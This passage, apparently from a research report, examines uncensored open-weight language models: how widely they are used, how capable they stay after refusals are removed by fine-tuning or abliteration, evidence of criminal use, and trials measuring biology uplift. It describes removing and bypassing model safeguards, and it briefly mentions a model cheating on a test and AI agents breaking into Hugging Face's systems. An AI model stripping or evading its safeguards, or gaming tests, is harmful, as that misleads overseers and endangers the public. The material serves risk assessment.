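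The remaining figure still includes models that nobody altered. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards, including base models, which never had refusals to remove. Five of the ten most downloaded models on their list are base models. The most downloaded of all is one of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1 from the French company Mistral, with almost 20 million downloads. Together the five have about 50 million downloads, out of roughly 180 million for the whole list. The list's download total therefore partly reflects demand for ordinary models rather than uncensored ones.

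Sokhansanj's keyword search has a similar weakness. Many people use "roleplay" for models that write interactive fiction, which a model can do well with its refusals intact. The search also misses altered models whose makers describe them in other words.

The makers' own figures are harder to check. Weidmann told the Financial Times, according to The Irish Times, that people had used his program to create more than 3,500 models and had downloaded these 13 million times. 10a Labs's figures imply only about 800 originals made with the program by early March 2026. Weidmann may have been including compressed copies, or people may have made many new models that spring.

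### Running a model, or renting one

Most uncensored models are small enough to run on a home computer. In 10a Labs's data, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. In Sokhansanj's data, the most common size is about 8 billion. A model of that size takes up roughly 16 gigabytes and fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer. Compressed versions can run on a phone.

The largest open-weight models are far too big to run at home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Hadley calls their size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", since an organisation with enough computing power could run an altered version of one and let anyone with an account use it.

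Companies already sell access to other altered models in this way. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports on Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". In September 2026 the company was offering an altered version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, customers can use the model through a web browser or connect it to their own software. The company says it wants to help security teams reproduce attackers' methods so they can defend against them. It let customers add their own safeguards but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

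Venice.ai, another commercial service, offers 144 models, most of which it does not advertise as uncensored. 10a Labs found that the company had commissioned an uncensored model from Eric Hartford and charged $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Other people then published 73 copies of that model on Hugging Face, so anyone could run it without paying Venice.ai.

Services like these were still rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. These services let people with no technical skill use uncensored models, but the provider can monitor accounts, ban customers and hand records to the police, so someone planning a serious crime has good reason to run a weaker model on their own machine instead.

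### Who uses them

Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of the 8,608 repositories, with figures missing for about a tenth of them. By comparison, a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. One person can account for many downloads, since a program may fetch the files again each time it starts on a new rented computer. The figures also leave out copies from other websites and people who use a hosted service.

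10a Labs searched the code-sharing website GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were programs for processing documents. 10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous.

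No application could count as harmless under this scheme. Even a program that summarises documents would be classed as ambiguous if it ran on an uncensored model. The 25% also measures what programmers published, regardless of how often it was used, so a malware generator with no users counts as much as a chatbot with thousands.

Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious applications. They found 229 applications on GitHub, had two security professionals review them by hand, and classed 14 (about 6%) as malicious. They judged most of the others to have benign purposes. Of the 14, eleven were for sexual or otherwise offensive role-play and three were for writing sexual stories. The two studies used different categories and covered different periods, so the share of malicious applications may not have quadrupled between them.

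Making more models doesn't seem to lead people to build more applications. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, months before Weidmann's program appeared, while Ollama was making models easier to install. Programmers also favour a few familiar models. Hartford's Dolphin family runs 30% of the applications, mainly, it seems, because Ollama offers it by default.

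Commercial websites show more clearly what people pay for. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that run on uncensored models. Sexual role-play was the most common offering, found on 37 of them, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users and subscriptions starting at $19.99 a month. Journalists had found prompts from its users describing child sexual abuse. Some of this business is sexual role-play between adults, which is legal in many places, so a count of services doesn't show how much of the business is criminal.

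About 71% of these services also offered censored or closed models. On the role-play service, the more expensive subscriptions included GPT-4. Customers evidently wanted something the uncensored models did not provide, although the services may have offered the filtered models for ordinary tasks. Criminals might also want both. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers wrote basic malware with an uncensored model and then improved it with a more capable filtered one.

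### Criminals and extremists

Criminals discuss uncensored models. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved them. About 60% of the listings promoted applications, including WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. In the rest, experienced users explained how to set up an alternative at home and recommended particular models. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not how many customers there are or whether the products work.

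A conversation that Alice found on another criminal forum bears more directly on whether users switch to uncensored models when a model refuses them. NPR reports that someone asked how to get around a model's safeguards to use AI for scam calls, and another user recommended Weidmann's program. Nobody knows whether the first user took the advice.

The same story mentions a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. The claim may be a boast, and people also call a closed model "uncensored" when they have tricked it into answering.

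Hadley reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 AI-assisted plots and attacks, with over 70 deaths. This is the most serious evidence of misuse, but it covers AI tools of every kind, and attackers have also used popular chatbots with safeguards in place. The total is therefore weak evidence about uncensored models in particular.

All these counts probably miss a lot of use, because a model run on someone's own computer leaves no record with its developer. Researchers can see applications on GitHub and advertisements on forums, but not private conversations. The known cases may be unusual, because they involve people who boasted, advertised or got caught.

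Even with better records of misuse, it would still be unclear how much harm uncensored models add. If a scam caller used one to write a script, the victims might have lost just as much money, or far less, to a script copied from a website.

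## How capable uncensored models are compared with filtered ones

Someone refused by a filtered model can get the same help from an uncensored one only if it is as capable as the model that refused. It may be less capable because removing the refusals damaged it, because it is a small model chosen to run on a home computer, or because even the largest open-weight models may be less capable than the best closed ones. Removing refusals often does only slight damage, so an uncensored model tends to be about as capable as the model it came from. Its size and age usually affect its capability more than the removal does.

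### What removing refusals changes

Dombrowski and colleagues built their Safety Gap Toolkit to measure how much dangerous ability lies behind a model's refusals. To help a misuser, a model has to answer the dangerous question and also get the answer right. Testing both at once would take a set of realistic weapons questions with expert answers. The researchers knew of no such set and thought that publishing one could be a security risk, so they measured the two parts separately and multiplied them:

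effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × share of related exam questions answered correctly

The safety gap is the difference between this figure for a model as released and for the same model without its refusals.

Another language model wrote the requests, which were 1,111 harmful questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The exam was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on the same subjects. Most of these questions are harmless in themselves. The researchers recorded whichever option the model rated most likely, so refusals could not lower its score.

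Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which have between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. As released, the Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. After their refusal behavior was removed, they answered up to 95%. Their exam scores barely changed, which suggests that refusal training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge.

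Exam scores rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and the safety gap grew with them. The gap can be illustrated by multiplying each model's exam score by the share of dangerous requests it answers. If both models answered 95% of those requests after losing their refusals, the small one would get 0.52 and the large one 0.81. If both answered 5% beforehand, both would get less than 0.05. A developer who tests only the released version would therefore see a low result at every size and miss how much more someone could get from misusing the larger model.

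These scores are rough. A model that knew nothing would still guess about a quarter of the four-option questions correctly, so it could score over 0.2 if it never refused. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that the scores are too high if models handle dangerous questions less well than harmless ones.

An altered model could also lose some general ability, and how much depends on the method, the model and the task. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuned models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals on harmless trivia questions, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliterated models did about as well as before. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports a similar result for six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, whose scores on a broad knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

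Losses are larger on harder problems. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models that work through a problem step by step before answering. After abliteration, they did worse on ten of twelve tests of mathematics, science and reasoning, typically losing 5% to 30% of their original score (a 30% loss would take a model from 60% to 42%). *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found effects ranging from small changes to severe damage, including a loss of 53 percentage points on one programming test.

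Abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, can also change its judgement. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), researchers gave original and abliterated versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen the same evidence about financial markets. The altered versions bet on a good outcome 7 to 12 percentage points more often and expressed less doubt, though no version predicted the market better than a coin toss. If the same happens outside finance, an uncensored model might encourage a misuser to pursue a plan that won't work.

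### Small models and the largest open-weight ones

The typical uncensored model has about 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*.

But small models improve quickly. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year earlier or less, according to its *Open-weight models*. This suggests that a home user can run a model roughly as good as last year's best. People who spend more on hardware can run newer models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, and jyn.dev, a personal blog, estimates that the hardware to run a GLM "flash" model costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000.

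Renting a large model costs much less. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cost of long simulated attacks on a computer network. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models.

Someone who wants to misuse a model for hacking may not need an altered version. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular gave 13 attack scenarios to GLM-5.3, which refused none. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers easily got past the refusals. The size of the best open-weight models is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for people who insist on running them privately.

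### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The clearest test of what an attacker could do with an open-weight model comes from OpenAI, which released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. To find an upper limit, they assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training systems, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch, but could train an existing one much further. Few of the hobbyists who upload uncensored models have anything like these resources.

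Researchers first rewarded a model during training for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests. They then trained it to do better at biology and hacking.

For biology, they taught it to search the web more effectively and gave it specialist training material. Four tests followed:

- Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about zero because it refused. The fine-tuned one beat the experts' score of 20%.
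- Multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, with answers that may require asking the scientists who did the work. The model did well.
- Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols, the written procedures for experiments. It did worse than the experts, who scored 54%.
- Explaining why an experiment failed, using 52 protocols that biologists with PhDs had used themselves and that were not online. It again did worse than the experts.

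The researchers compared these results with those of a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, without refusals. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of biological capability, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed system, as High. So even after an expensive attack, gpt-oss remained less capable in biology than the leading closed models.

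The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally stronger than the other open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), but it had a clear lead only in explaining failed experiments. On most of the tests, at least one of these models scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was already available, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

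Training for hacking improved performance much less. The researchers used 264 challenges from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In simulated networks that required longer attacks, every model, including o3, failed unless it received hints.

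Removing refusals could not help here, because the original model had never refused these tasks. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching code on a private machine, but might well be noticed making them on a live system.

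The study also tested a precaution OpenAI had taken with gpt-oss, which was to roughly halve several sets of biology data in its early training. The researchers took o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without this reduction, trained it to stop refusing, and compared it with gpt-oss. The two did about equally well in biology, so halving the data seems to have made little difference. This is weak evidence about removing a hazardous subject altogether, which is a much bigger change.

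OpenAI gave the extra training only to gpt-oss and compared it with other open-weight models in their ordinary state. With the same training, the other models would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less to what was already available. The comparison therefore errs on the side of caution for a decision about releasing gpt-oss, but it underestimates what an attacker could already do with the other models.

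A better-prepared attacker, however, might get more from gpt-oss than the researchers did. They list small training sets and fairly simple tools among the study's limits, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn that a series of releases, each adding little, could eventually bring open-weight models to the High level.

### How far the best open-weight models are behind

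OpenAI's comparison is now out of date because developers have since released much stronger open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that an early successor, Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025), was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. By June 2026, open-weight models had improved much more. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

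Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before its weights came out, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. The institutes switched off the filters around the closed US models, so the results show capabilities that those filters would normally block.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits, which are code that turns a flaw into an attack, for 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The gap was wider at the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the most capable US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

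The other test simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it a way in. But the simulated network had no defenders and set off no alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

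In July 2026, an uncensored Kimi K3 would have helped a malicious hacker more than earlier open-weight models, but much less than the best closed models without their filters. The premise that uncensored models can do whatever a filtered one could was therefore false for hacking at that time.

Researchers often express such differences as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and that of an equally capable open-weight model. In 2026, AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and the higher from simulated networks, where it matched a model almost seven months older. Lyptus Research put the hacking lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI estimates the lag in general ability from an index that combines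 many tests, and CAISI (2026) has estimated the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Source | Date | What it measures | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
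| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model | 6–7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tests and models. For example, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall, while AISI found that it matched a closed model five months older on short hacking tasks. The figures are also averages or comparisons with past models, so they can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match an unusually large advance.

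Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model's memory of the code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. The original code was in the model's training data, which could make the planted flaws easier to spot. Help Net Security notes that Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation doesn't necessarily distort estimates of how far open models lag behind them. But it does make scores a poorer guide to performance on unfamiliar software.

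None of the lags in the table is for biology, and AISI warns against extending its result to other subjects. The best closed models have certainly improved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. In OpenAI's tests of August 2025, the fine-tuned gpt-oss still did worse than experts at finding faults in protocols. The open-weight models of 2026 are probably better at this, because their general ability has risen so much, but a lag measured on hacking is a poor basis for estimating how much better. Higher scores would not necessarily mean more help for a novice.

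### What a delay is worth

If open-weight models match each closed model after some months, a filter on a frontier model delays misuse of its new abilities until an equally capable uncensored model is available. Misusers will still have better tools next year than they have now, because the frontier keeps advancing and open-weight models follow it.

Writing browser exploits is one example. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The model was far better than its predecessors at turning flaws into complete attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name this as one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding it from general release.

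The company instead gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 others. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, they were to find and fix flaws in their own code before this model or a similar one became widely available.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. When Anthropic later ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). The difference is small enough to be chance.

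Anthropic also abliterated GLM-5.3, which weakened its refusals but left it able to do most of its normal tasks. If Z.ai kept to its two-week schedule, anyone could download the weights from about 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos announcement. By September, a company was renting out an altered version.

On this evidence, Anthropic's limits on who could use the model delayed public access to one dangerous ability by nearly five months. A filter on a public version could have achieved the same delay only if it had reliably blocked requests for exploits.

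The delay may be longer for Mythos Preview's abilities as a whole. Anthropic's figures cover one kind of task, and the company competes with Z.ai. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. On the same measure, GLM-5.3 only matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

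The value of such a delay depends on the kind of harm. If a filter stops a fraud in May, the victim keeps the money even if an uncensored model appears in October, so a delay prevents some fraud even when nobody prepares for what comes next. But a flaw in a program remains until somebody repairs it. Suppose a browser has 100 flaws that a new model could exploit, and an equally capable uncensored model appears five months later. If the browser's makers repair 15 flaws a month, attackers will find 25 left, but if they repair none, the filter will only have postponed the attacks.

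Some defenders did use the time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how AI became much better at finding flaws in the Firefox browser within a few months. Mozilla credits better models and its own improved methods of using them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the number of disclosed software flaws jumped after Mythos Preview appeared, which suggests that others were finding them too.

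Users remain exposed to a software flaw until they install the update that repairs it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a repair because some users update slowly. Attackers can also learn about the flaw from the repair itself. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox repairs into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

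Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke into them, and Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, thinks this is overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Five months may be enough for a browser maker with its own security engineers to prepare, but a hospital with old equipment and few technical staff could still be unprepared when the uncensored model arrives.

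## Whether language models add anything to a search engine

Removing a model's refusals matters only if its answers help someone do harm that would be harder without the model. Many people doubt that such a model would help that person more than a search engine does. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by giving some people a language model and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do. The best-known trials are about biology, where a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

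### The case for the search engine

Much of the dangerous information is easy to find. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report from the US research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) found that the worrying answers they got from language models generally matched what was already on the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that people in the company's trial found laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens more easily than the company had expected. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) warn against publishing the weights of more capable models, but they accept that public sources contain enough to work out several ways of obtaining the 1918 influenza virus.

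Knowing what to do is also only part of carrying out an attack. An attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, avoid police attention, and acquire tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a cell culture free of contamination.

Past attacks fit this view. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of terrorism covering 50 years, in which 36 of 209,706 attacks used a biological weapon, killing about nine people in total. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use botulinum toxin and failed. But Mouton and colleagues attribute that failure to the cult's poor understanding of the bacterium, and a language model might supply such missing knowledge.

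Whether a search engine is as good as a model depends on the kind of help someone needs. A person learning to brew beer at home might need to find a single fact, such as the temperature that kills yeast. They might need to combine scattered facts to work out a recipe for their own equipment from five guides that disagree. They might need to troubleshoot a batch that has turned sour. They also have to do some work by hand, such as keeping the equipment sterile.

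A search engine is very good at finding facts. It will also find the five guides, but the reader has to reconcile them, and it helps with the sour batch only if somebody has described a similar one. Neither a search engine nor a model can do the manual work, though a video may teach it better than text does. Models could therefore add nothing to a search engine for finding facts but still help with combining them and with troubleshooting.

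### The first trials

In 2023 Gopal and colleagues gave 17 people in the Boston area two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight model. They used Meta's own version, which refuses harmful requests, and an uncensored one that the researchers had trained further on virology papers. The participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. They played a bioterrorist who is open about his aims, and tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus partly because people now have some immunity to it, which makes it unlikely to spread.

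Meta's version almost always refused. The uncensored version nearly always tried to answer, and all but one of the participants found it much more helpful. Nobody collected all the necessary information in the one to three hours they had, though one person came very close. The model's false statements and invented references wasted a lot of the participants' time. When the researchers questioned the model themselves, ignoring its mistakes, they got all the key information in under an hour.

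This trial shows, unsurprisingly, that an uncensored model gives more information than one that refuses. It had no group with only a search engine, so it doesn't show how much the model adds to what people can already find on the web.

Mouton and colleagues did include a group with only internet access. They formed 15 teams of three people, and each team planned a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

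Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no team produced a satisfactory plan. One of the models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to the internet. A team that used this model said it saved time but offered nothing beyond the scientific literature.

Another team, whose members were skilled in jailbreaking, produced the highest-scoring plan. Mouton and colleagues credit the team's careful reading of scientific papers rather than its access to a model. The plan also skipped the final round of review, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. A team's membership seemed to affect its score more than access to a model did.

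OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse. Everyone had up to five hours for five tasks, one on each stage of creating a biological threat. On accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could explain either one.

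Walsh (2024) thought that both organisations might have overstated their results, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although its teams had only written plans.

These trials are a poor guide to current models. They used models from 2023, and the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI tested could not search the web or use other tools. They were also small. OpenAI acknowledges that its trial of 100 people could detect only very large effects, and RAND's main comparison used 12 plans.

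Refusals also complicate the results. Some of RAND's teams could not get answers, so their low scores partly reflect the refusals, and an uncensored model might have helped them more. OpenAI's biologists, whose model did not refuse, gained more than the students did. But the biologists also knew more about the subject to begin with, which may have let them make better use of the answers. OpenAI's results are not enough to separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of using a model that did not refuse.

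### Written problems

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices with much better models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all of them closed. Participants could use several models at once and check one against another. In the comparison condition, participants had the internet but no language model.

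The trial covered eight sets of tasks. In six of them, ten people from non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and film, answered difficult questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other two sets contained longer design and programming problems, for which the researchers recruited 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program. Each typically did one problem, either with models or without. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest problem.

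With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so they were right about three and a half times as often. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A 5% chance gives odds of about 0.053, and multiplying these by 4.16 gives about 0.22, which corresponds to a chance of roughly 18%.

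The gain was especially large on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Expert virologists who had the internet but no language models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison favours the novices, though, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on the virology test.

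On the longest problem the models made no clear difference. Everyone who attempted it received the scientific paper that described the method, and the novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this turned a search for the right source into an exercise in reading. (They also left a required section out of the instructions by accident, so the result is less reliable than the others.)

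If their explanation is right, it weakens the argument that public information is available to everyone. The internet-only novices could have found plenty of relevant material on most of the tasks, but they still got nearly all of them wrong. A novice who doesn't know which paper matters, or that it exists, can't search for it by name. A model can help by choosing the source, even when it adds no information beyond it.

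The novices also got less help from the models than they could have. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. People who are better at questioning models, or more willing to trust a correct answer, might gain more. The estimate is also uncertain because the results on six of the eight task sets come from the same ten people.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with models had little difficulty getting round the safeguards. They had a language model search the participants' written comments for signs of such difficulty, rather than asking them directly, and it found none for this group. Someone who met a refusal but did not write about it would count as having had no trouble. The method also recorded refusals by a language model for 22% of the participants in the comparison condition, where nobody had a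 language model, so it may be unreliable. Most of the tasks were also exam questions, so a safeguard that looks for an intention to cause harm would have had little to detect.

### Work in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work. In the summer of 2025, the trial brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

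The study randomly assigned its 153 participants to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Staff taught everyone to work safely and gave them four hours of training in using language models. After that, staff gave them no guidance or protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

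The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that the models helped or hindered.

The models did seem to help with growing cells. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and people with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

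Assembling DNA went less well. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices were poorly equipped to notice these errors. Participants asked the models an average of 23 questions a day, and 60% of them uploaded photographs to the models. The heaviest users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than the lightest users. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

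The trial supports the view that hands-on laboratory work is difficult. The participants had the equipment, the materials and eight weeks, which a real attacker might struggle to arrange, but only about one in 17 completed the core tasks. The difficulty varied by task. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group learned to do it.

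### What the laboratory trial can rule out

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that the trial could easily miss a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

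The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Under the assumptions of their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. They chose this analysis after the trial had ended, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

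If 10 of 1,000 novices would succeed at such a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 14 would succeed with models, but any number from 7 to 26 is plausible. Models could therefore slightly reduce the success rate, leave it unchanged or double it. They are unlikely to triple it, at least for tasks like these, with mid-2025 models and people of similar skill.

The trial therefore does not prove that models add nothing. Twice as many successes would be serious if the task were a step towards an epidemic. The trial is better evidence against the claim that by mid-2025 a chatbot could turn an ordinary novice into a competent virologist.

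### How both results can be true

Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could find or work out an answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could make something work. A model can greatly improve people's answers without improving their practical results if information is not what holds them back. Suppose 100 novices enter a laboratory and only five will ever manage the manual work. If those five can find the right protocol online within eight weeks, a model that gives the protocol to all 100 adds no successes.

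The tasks also differed in difficulty. The laboratory trial used standard techniques, and the participants could watch videos of people doing similar work. Many of the written questions were hard even for experts, who got less than a quarter of the virology test right.

Time may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Eight weeks is long enough to make up for a slow start, and a beginner can tell from a failed experiment that something is wrong. The written tests gave no such feedback. Zhang and colleagues found that the novices without models hardly improved with more time, so extra reading time alone might not have helped them much.

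Hong and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Tests of biological knowledge use questions that experts wrote in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Their participants may also have been poor at getting help from the models, in which case more practised users would do better. If this second explanation is right, the trial becomes less reassuring every year as people get more used to these tools.

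### Is tacit knowledge overrated?

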